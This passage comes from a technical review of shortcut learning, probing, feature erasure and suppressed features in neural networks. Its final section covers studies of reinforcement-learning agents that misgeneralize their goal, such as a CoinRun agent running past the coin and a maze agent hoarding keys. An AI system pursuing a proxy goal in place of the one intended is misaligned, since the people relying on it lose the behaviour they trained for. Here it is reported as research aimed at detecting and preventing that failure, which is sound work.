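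A handwritten one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a black rectangle looks more like a one. Suppose, for illustration, that a positive score means "truck", the class paired with the digit one. The lower half of the image contributes +1 for a truck and −1 for a car, and a black upper half contributes +3. A truck under a black rectangle then scores +4 and a car scores +2, so the network classifies both as trucks. Worst-group accuracy is 0%, even though the lower half always moves the score in the right direction.

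The black rectangle in this example adds a constant bias towards one class instead of just removing evidence. Fitting a new last layer on a balanced set avoids this problem because the images keep their digits, and the new layer can learn to give those digits no weight. High accuracy with a blank half is still good evidence that the network recognises the lower half, but low accuracy is hard to interpret.

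### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Kirichenko and colleagues present their findings as adding to those of Hermann and Lampinen. They accept that a network can suppress a useful feature when trained on data constructed to show this, but argue that networks represent such features well in many challenging practical cases.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how reliable the intended feature is. In Dominoes it is always right, so when the digit matches the label in 99% of images, only the intended feature predicts the label in the other 1%. Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments are consistent with this. Their networks always enhanced a feature that predicted the label perfectly when the other feature did not. When both features were perfect, one dominated, much as the digit does in Dominoes when it matches the label in every image.

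In the binary task, the hard feature was wrong in 10% of examples, so learning it would still have left errors to memorise. It was also harder to extract than a picture of a coat, because convolutional layers make some visual features decodable even with random weights, whereas a network has to learn to compute an XOR. Finally, 256 examples are few enough for a network to memorise, and once it has memorised the exceptions, learning the rule behind them would do little to reduce its training loss.

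### How a learned shortcut slows the intended feature

Memorisation matters because it can end training before a slowly learned feature emerges. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured the slowdown without memorisation by drawing new examples at every training step. (This is not the Qiu who introduced automatic feature reweighting.) They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on lists of +1s and −1s. In one version, the intended feature was the product of one set of entries, and the shortcut was the product of a smaller set, which made it easier to learn.

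Simpler shortcuts generally delayed learning of the intended feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature caused a delay. How often the shortcut matched the label made little difference up to a threshold, above which training time rose steeply. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. On data sets of limited size, slower learning led to worse final performance.

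Qiu and colleagues derive the slowdown from the loss. Let q be the share of examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong label, and suppose the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible but knows nothing else. It then gives the correct label a probability of 1 − q on common examples and q on rare ones. With logistic loss, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer:

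- common examples: a share of 1 − q, each pushing with strength q
- rare examples: a share of q, each pushing with strength 1 − q

The total push towards the intended feature is 2q(1 − q). Without a shortcut, the network would start by giving each class a probability of ½, so the total push would be ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the push by

4q(1 − q)

This factor is 0.19 when 5% of examples contradict the shortcut, as in Waterbirds, 0.04 when 1% do, and zero when none do. That fits the Dominoes results, where contradicting the shortcut in 1% of images was enough for the network to learn the lower half over 500 passes through the data. The formula also suggests that the shortcut alone doesn't explain the poor result on the binary task. A cue that is wrong 20% of the time leaves 64% of the push, so the small training set probably contributed.

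Even when the shortcut predicts every training label, the network can learn something about the intended feature before it becomes confident in the shortcut. This may be why, at a 100% match, the Dominoes encoder learned about sevens and nines but not about the harder photographs.

### XOR data with a linear shortcut

Qiu and colleagues' derivation starts from a network that has already learned the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead followed a two-layer network from random weights to the end of training. The network was trained in the usual way on small batches of new examples. Each input has d entries of +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they match. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction q of examples. The remaining entries are noise.

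Each hidden unit adds up the inputs with its own weights, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Learning goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on, every unit pushes the answer in the direction of the shortcut.
2. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially until the network follows the shortcut on nearly every input. The weights for XOR also grow, but from a much smaller start.
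3. For most of training, the shortcut's growth slows down while its strength holds back the XOR weights.

The shortcut has a head start because the third entry predicts the label by itself. Neither of the first two does, so training pushes a unit towards XOR only to the extent that the unit already responds to the right combination of them. The XOR weights can grow at about the same proportional rate as the shortcut weights, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d.

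In the last phase, the shortcut weight w of a unit changes at each step by an amount proportional to

η w (1 − q − ψ(γ))

Here η is the learning rate, γ is the average size of the score that the shortcut produces, and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ) turns this score into a probability. The weight grows while the network's confidence in the shortcut is below the shortcut's accuracy, 1 − q. The main term in the growth of the XOR weights contains the factor e^−γ, so it shrinks quickly as the network becomes more confident.

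LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem covers shortcuts that are almost perfect. It requires q to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of rare examples has to approach zero as inputs get longer. After roughly log(d)/η steps, with high probability,

accuracy on common examples ≥ 1 − d^−C

accuracy on rare examples ≤ d^−C

where C is a positive constant. As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the common examples and 0 on the rare ones. Without the shortcut, a network of this kind would have learned XOR in about that many steps. The theorem doesn't say what happens if training continues for much longer. It also doesn't bound the accuracy of a probe, though the proof shows that the XOR weights in the hidden layer stay small.

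Other theory with simpler assumptions also finds that the network learns the shortcut first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a network in a regime where it trains almost like a linear model. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature in the input and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. With 95% agreement, this happens if the shortcut is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature.

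### When a fixed share of examples contradicts the shortcut

If q stays constant as inputs get longer, however, LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the shortcut weights to grow until confidence exceeds 1 − q. The formula would then turn negative and the weights would begin to shrink, which would weaken the suppression and might allow the model to learn XOR.

In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, when q was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units learned XOR around step 500. The units that learned XOR and the units that kept the shortcut each had small weights on the other feature, so the network had split into separate subnetworks. It never fully unlearned the shortcut, but the XOR subnetwork was larger when more examples contradicted the shortcut.

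They have no proof for a whole network in this case, but they solve a simplified version with one hidden unit. Its XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R(q) = 2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

The logarithm in the formula is the background's weight from the two-cue example, and 2q(1 − q) is the total push from Qiu and colleagues' argument. The table applies the formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

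| Share of examples that contradict the shortcut | Growth rate of XOR weight | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.396 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.280 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

In this simplified model, XOR always overtakes the shortcut eventually. But a network that stops training at time 50 would learn XOR if 5% of examples contradict the shortcut, and would still follow the shortcut if 1% do. So whether a network has learned the intended feature can depend on when training stops.

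### What this justifies in deep feature reweighting

LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that, when the correlation is constant, the separate subnetworks justify the assumption behind deep feature reweighting (DFR) that standard training learns both features. They suggest that DFR works by finding the XOR subnetwork and giving it more weight. Qiu and colleagues observed this directly in their networks, where retraining the last layer sharply reduced the weights on shortcut units relative to those on units for the intended feature.

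The support comes only from simulations and a one-unit model. The full proof covers only the case where XOR remains suppressed, so it gives no reason to expect DFR to work when the shortcut is almost perfect. Qiu and colleagues add that shortcut units take up capacity, so a small network may never learn the intended feature.

The separation of the two features is also less certain in image networks. Qiu and colleagues fitted separate last layers to the shortcut and the intended feature, and found that few units had large weights in both. This is consistent with separate subnetworks, but Le and colleagues found units in a skin-lesion network that appeared to respond to both the lesion and the patch.

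The XOR simulations also don't explain why a network would still represent a feature without using it at the end of training. Once enough examples contradict the shortcut, the network eventually classifies both common and rare examples correctly. It represents XOR and uses it, so DFR has nothing left to fix. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, retraining the last layer likewise helped most early in training. With unlimited data, a gap between representing a feature and using it may be only a temporary stage of training.

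Real training sets are finite, which could make the gap permanent. Once a network classifies even the rare training images correctly, as happened on Waterbirds, further training does little to increase the weight its last layer gives the bird. This explanation is plausible, but neither theory covers it, because both assume a constant supply of new examples.

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) study a fixed data set and prove that a two-layer network starting from very small weights soon comes to depend on units that point in just a few directions. For XOR-like data, and under one assumption that they checked by experiment, they show that this simplicity bias gets stronger as the loss approaches zero. They conclude that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions, and their experiments with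 Dominoes images support this. More training can therefore help a network learn the intended feature while new examples keep arriving, but may narrow what the network represents once it has fitted a fixed data set.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also change which feature a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks at a range of learning rates and tested most of them on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

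| Data set and network | Training examples that contradict the shortcut | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Two digits side by side, ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Digit and photograph, ResNet-18 | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Digit and photograph, fully connected network | 25% | 35.2% | 35.4% |

The digit-and-photograph images extend Dominoes to ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The learning rate hardly affected the fully connected network, even though its training data contained more examples that contradict the shortcut. The learning rate also had a modest effect on a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

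Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large training steps to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut and misclassifies the rare examples where it fails. Large steps make the network's weights and scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these wrong answers. Logistic loss is high for confident errors and close to zero for confident correct answers, so the rare examples come to dominate training.

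Suppose that, in a two-class problem, 2.5% of examples contradict the shortcut and the network scores every example by the shortcut alone. These rare examples account for 16% of the total push on the weights when the score has a magnitude of 2, and 91% when it has a magnitude of 6. The rare examples and the rest push equally at a magnitude of ln(0.975/0.025) = 3.66, which is where the shortcut stops growing in LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula. A large learning rate may help by carrying the network far past this point, so that the rare examples push strongly against the shortcut.

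The peak share of the training loss that came from rare examples strongly predicted a network's accuracy on the unbiased test, which supports this account. However, on the digit-and-photograph images, changing the batch size or momentum instead produced accuracies from about 26% to 46%, almost the same range as changing the learning rate.

Large learning rates also made individual units in the encoder's output respond more selectively to the correct class. On coloured digits, the average selectivity score of a ResNet-18 ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across learning rates. But selectivity is different from decodability, because a linear probe can combine many weakly selective units. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, the learning rate and other settings mostly affected how much the classifier used the bird, and had little effect on how well a new last layer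 could decode it.

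## Evidence from interventions: whether a decodable feature affects the output

Researchers train probes and refit last layers on labels that were not in the original network's training data. The shape probes, for instance, learned from cue-conflict images labelled by shape. A probe may therefore compute a feature that the network never computed. In the earlier example of two numbers that either match or differ, a probe with its own hidden layer could learn to compare them even if no later layer of the network did. Even when the network did compute the feature, its later layers may not use it.

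### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't predict random tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

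| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the largest does almost as well on arbitrary ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may be more accurate on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify there.

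Accuracy on random tags also depends on the network, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out this flaw in the control. The probe it introduces reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the random labels to a specific confound. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat this control by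 an average of 0.284 in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For Waterbirds, the equivalent would be shuffling the bird labels among images with the same background. A probe that reads only the background would do equally well on real and shuffled labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. High selectivity does not show whether the network uses the property.

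### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes could find a property that was useless during training. They trained networks on MultiNLI examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary MultiNLI examples. They then probed both sets of networks for the tense of new sentences, where guessing is right half the time.

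| Network and its initial word vectors | Tense varied in training | Tense constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors, pretrained | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network, pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Sum of word vectors, random | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Recurrent network, random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Making tense useless for the task barely changed the probes' accuracy. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors, much as ImageNet pretraining supplied most of what last-layer retraining recovered on Waterbirds. But even networks that started from random word vectors encoded tense somewhat above chance, whether or not it varied in the training data.

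Ravichander and colleagues found the same result for pure noise in a synthetic task. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance. The probes did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

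### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, deleting that property from its activations should change its behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction. For a direction w of length one, the activations h become h − (h·w)w.
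3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the edited activations through the rest of the network and measure its accuracy.
5. Compare the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

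| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
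| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing part-of-speech information harmed the model's output a lot, but erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes decode those boundaries well. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure.

The phrase-boundary result applies only to the final layer, and BERT may already have used the boundaries in earlier layers. The words to predict were also visible in the input, which is why accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to between 56% and 57%, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

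### How reliable erasure is

INLP can delete too much. Erasing grammatical relations took 738 directions from a layer with 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions was almost as harmful. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove less. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Each cell in the table gives word accuracy after erasing the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions.

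| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7%, 4.7% | 79.5%, 94.0% | 86.8%, 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6%, 4.9% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0%, 90.2% | 86.9%, 94.1% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses either one. The newer methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses all three, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing the 45 tags lowers performance by 23 to 29 points instead of about 80.

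Other experiments delete too little, often only the single direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a layer that stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, deleting that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network fails if its later layers read the first number and is unaffected if they read the second. The property is still there in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

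Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models. On a bracket-counting task, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe was still perfect. On two other tasks, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the models ignored the property. But deleting directions repeatedly, as INLP does, removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions of the same size removed at most 4%. Sharma and colleagues found that erasing bracket depth left accuracy intact on harder tasks, so that result should also be checked by refitting a probe after the deletion.

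Even thorough linear erasure may not remove all the information about a feature. In one of Jiang's models, a new probe's accuracy fell to chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored interventions for both kinds of error. Completeness (C) measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity (S) here means how little it disturbs other properties. They estimated both with separately trained probes and defined reliability as 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that changes nothing therefore has zero reliability, even though its selectivity is perfect.

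They tested interventions on subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", an intervention should change the grammatical number of "boy" without affecting "keys". No method was reliable in every layer, but switching a property to another value was far more reliable than removing it. On Waterbirds, a better test than deleting the internal bird signal would therefore be to switch it from landbird to waterbird and check whether the classifier's answer changes to match.

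### Three ways a decodable feature can fail to drive the output

An intervention that leaves the answer unchanged can have several explanations. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a November 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, offers a useful formula for separating them. Let m be the margin, meaning the score of one class minus the score of another, and let δh be the change in the activations when a feature changes. For small changes,

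effect on m ≈ ∇m · δh = Σₖ (∂m/∂hₖ) δhₖ

The gradient ∇m shows how strongly and in which direction each unit affects the margin. The effect is the sum of the units' signed contributions.

In the two-cue example, the background cue indicates land and has a weight of 2.94, and the bird cue flips from landbird (−1) to waterbird (+1).

| Case | Weight on the bird cue | Change in score when the bird flips | Predicted class |
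|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | 0 | 0 | Stays "landbird" |
| Outvoted | 2.20 | +4.40, from −5.14 to −0.74 | Stays "landbird" |
| Cancelling | 2.20 in one unit, −2.20 in another | 4.40 − 4.40 = 0 | Stays "landbird" |

A probe finds the bird in all three cases, and refitting the last layer on a balanced set fixes all three, so neither method distinguishes them. The score identifies the outvoted case. Detecting cancellation requires intervening on part of the network. Reducing the second unit's response by 10% changes its contribution from −4.40 to −3.96, while the first unit still contributes 4.40, so the bird has a net effect of +0.44.

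A network's design can prevent some activations from affecting its output. Some vision transformers classify an image from one special position and ignore the final activations of the image patches. Shu edited those activations for 1,024 images, and the scores did not change at all. This may help explain why replacing late patch activations had no effect in Huang and Chang's experiment, even though they could decode an object count from them.

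The tests on grey backgrounds showed that Waterbirds networks are mostly an example of outvoting. Measuring only whether the predicted class changes would miss the effect of an outvoted feature, so Elazar and colleagues also compared BERT's full word probabilities before and after erasure. When the words were visible, erasing information about phrase boundaries changed these probabilities no more than random deletion did, so outvoting is an unlikely explanation in that case.

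### Contributions that cancel

Shu tested for cancellation in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, by blending a faint texture into the background of bird photographs without altering the bird. Shu then measured how much this changed two margins between a waterbird and a landbird: American coot against brambling, and black swan against ruffed grouse.

Shu used separate images to select two groups of 384 units in one layer, group A for the coot margin and group B for the swan margin. Each group seemed to oppose the background's overall effect on its margin. On 264 new images, Shu reduced one group's response to the texture by 10% and left its response to the original photograph unchanged. The table shows the average change in the size of the background's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a class-score unit.

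| Units damped | Coot against brambling | Swan against grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Damping group A made the background matter more for the coot margin and less for the swan margin. Both margins come from the same run of the network, so the units' activations are identical for both. Group A therefore reduces the background's effect on the coot margin and increases its effect on the swan margin, so any description of these units as using or suppressing the background must specify the output.

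The changes are tiny, partly because the texture and the damping are both slight. They are also averages, and only 97 of the 264 images showed both shifts for group A.

Cancellation is also not a general explanation of how networks ignore backgrounds. For a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of pets, Shu added up the contributions from units with positive weights (U₊) and from those with negative weights (U₋), and computed

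R = (U₊ + U₋)² / (U₊² + U₋²)

R is 0 if the two sums cancel completely and 2 if they are equal and reinforce each other. It averaged 0.91 for changes to the background and 1.09 for changes to the animal, so the background's contributions cancelled only slightly. In ViT-B/16, a similar ratio across computational paths was only 0.28, but it was just as low for random changes to the activations, so the strong cancellation there seems to be a property of the network rather than a learned way of ignoring backgrounds.

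The formula also explains why steering can be unreliable. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. This fixes δh, but the gradient depends on the prompt. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shu made the same edit under two prompt formats with the same pair of possible answers. The average effect was +6.5 thousandths of a unit with one format and −1.8 thousandths with the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect was positive with both. The result of a steering test on one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

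### A suppressed feature that stays recoverable

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) suppressed a feature in networks small enough to trace every contribution. Each network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. Two of them, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis in the hidden layer. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the output layer to keep B's output near zero while still reconstructing the other features.

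B's output then no longer distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, with an average AUROC of 0.505 across 100 networks. Restoring only the constant added to B's output raised the average to 0.815. B had kept a positive weight in every network, but training had made the constant so negative that the sum was almost always below zero. The output layer replaces negative sums with zero. This is a form of outvoting in which a constant overrides the feature. The gradient formula would not detect it, because small changes have no effect while the sum stays below zero.

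A larger output also doesn't prove recovery. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the negative sums with their absolute values, B's output rose, but more so for inputs that contained only A. The AUROC of B's output was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

The researchers used 30 pairs of networks to compare freezing the encoder with training it along with the rest of the network. Freezing the encoder guaranteed that B would remain in the hidden layer.

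| Way of detecting B after suppression | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the constant restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe on the hidden layer | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Flexible probe (decision trees) | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Flexible probe, with noise added to the hidden layer | 0.915 | 0.502 |

Once the encoder could change, linear probes could barely decode B, although a flexible probe could still decode it slightly. This loss came mainly from training the other outputs. Training them alone shrank B's contribution to the hidden layer from 0.2 to 0.0025, while training only B's output left it at 0.176. B was statistically independent of the other features, so any contribution it made to their reconstruction was an error that training removed.

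An unused feature can therefore fade if it interferes with features the network uses. The bird in Waterbirds differs because it helps to predict the label, and these networks are tiny and use synthetic data. In these networks, removing B with LEACE also more than doubled the error on A, because the two share an axis. A drop in performance after an erasure may therefore come from damage to a neighbouring feature.

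### Two senses of representation

In one sense, a network represents whatever someone can read out of its activations. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define this formally. If π is a readout procedure, then activations h represent a signal s exactly when

π(h) = s

The definition does not depend on what caused the activations. Onoo and colleagues tested it by adding noise to the activations of image networks and searching for an input image that would produce the noisy activations. In the early and middle layers of VGG19, an older image network, they recovered a close match to the original image even after adding heavy noise. By this standard, a layer represents a great deal, including details that may never affect the network's answer.

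In the other sense, the one in Harding's criteria, a network represents only information that it uses itself. Onoo and colleagues trace a related idea to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who held that a state's content depends on its function for whatever part of the system uses it.

The choice of readout, π, can connect the two senses. In one of their examples, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. The readout is the person's report, so the brain activity misrepresents the rope as a snake. A duck in a forest can be treated the same way. The encoder's output represents a waterbird if π is a probe trained on a balanced set, but a landbird if π is the network's own last layer.

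## Studies of agents that pursue the wrong goal

Many game-playing agents have two readouts of the same hidden layers. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for certain outcomes. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses each action, together with a critic, which estimates value, the reward the agent can expect from its current position onwards. Training uses this estimate to judge the actor's choices. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents whose actor and critic share one convolutional network, much like two last layers on the same encoder.

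They define goal misgeneralization by behaviour: in new conditions, the agent earns little of its training reward R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. An agent that gets stuck or dies has failed in capability instead. To separate the two cases formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

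p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum adds up how likely each possible goal R makes the path, weighted by the goal's prior probability η(R). The second does the same for fixed rules d that turn observations into actions without any goal. Misgeneralization means the reward is low but the first sum is larger than the second on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this on simulated paths in a grid. A path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random.

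This definition covers both an agent that never learned to recognise the intended goal and one that recognises it but pursues a different one, because it does not refer to hidden layers.

### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin corresponds to the bird in Waterbirds, and the end of the level corresponds to a background that matches the label in every training image.

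To find out what the critic had learned, researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. An actor that sought out the states the critic values most would have stopped at the wall, because the critic's estimate peaks just in front of it, where the coin lies in training. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same rewards. The actor moves right, while the critic's estimate depends on being at the wall.

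These tests suggest that the network doesn't represent the coin as valuable, since the coin doesn't change the critic's estimate of value. They don't show whether the network represents the coin at all. The critic's output, like a classifier's answer, may not reflect everything that earlier layers represent. The shared layers could contain a coin signal to which the critic gives no weight, and a probe on those layers could test for it. The result is also an average, so the coin could raise the estimate in some images and lower it in others.

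Two other observations hint that the coin has some effect. Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels most affect the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they accept that the coin might still matter somewhat. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The real agent missed it less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end. If the coin changes what the actor does, some part of the network must detect it. The coin would then have a weak influence on the actor, usually outweighed by the tendency to run right.

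Other agents in the same study followed visual shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. The agent evidently recognised the gem's colour, but its choice doesn't show whether it also recognised the line's shape.

In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent still opened chests, so it hadn't lost the intended goal altogether, but it had also come to pursue keys, which were only a means to that goal.

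### How many training levels must separate the two goals

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. Similarly, networks trained on the stacked images of digits and clothes or vehicles learned about the lower half once 1% of images contradicted the digit.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the shortcut, in finer steps, in three grid worlds. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

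| Intended goal | Shortcut | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where it usually lies | 10% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish where it usually lies | 1% |

Langosco and colleagues didn't try nonzero shares below 2%, so their figure shows what was enough in CoinRun, not the minimum.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why levels that separate the two goals may not help when they are rare. Let α be the share of such levels, with the total reward in every level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the shortcut does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best. If α is 1%, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.01. If training stops within ε of the best average and α is no larger than ε, this agent meets the stopping criterion. The theorem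 shows that misgeneralization can happen under these conditions, but does not show that it will.

Their remedy resembles group DRO, which raises the weight of the group with the highest loss. The remedy selects training levels by regret, defined as the best achievable reward on a level minus the agent's own reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest method was given the exact best achievable reward and could edit levels. It worked in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share of separating levels they tested, down to 0.001%. When the same method estimated the best reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests,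 because high rewards in the critical levels were hard to reach by chance.

All these results concern the agents' behaviour, so they don't establish whether training on the extra levels taught the agents to recognise the coin or the cheese, or only gave more weight to a feature the network already represented.

### A maze agent with a readable map of the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the intended goal inside a misgeneralizing agent. The agent is a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching cheese in a maze. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions, each with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in the top right of the maze. The regions ranged from one cell to 15 by 15 cells. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the version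 with a 5-by-5 region and tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

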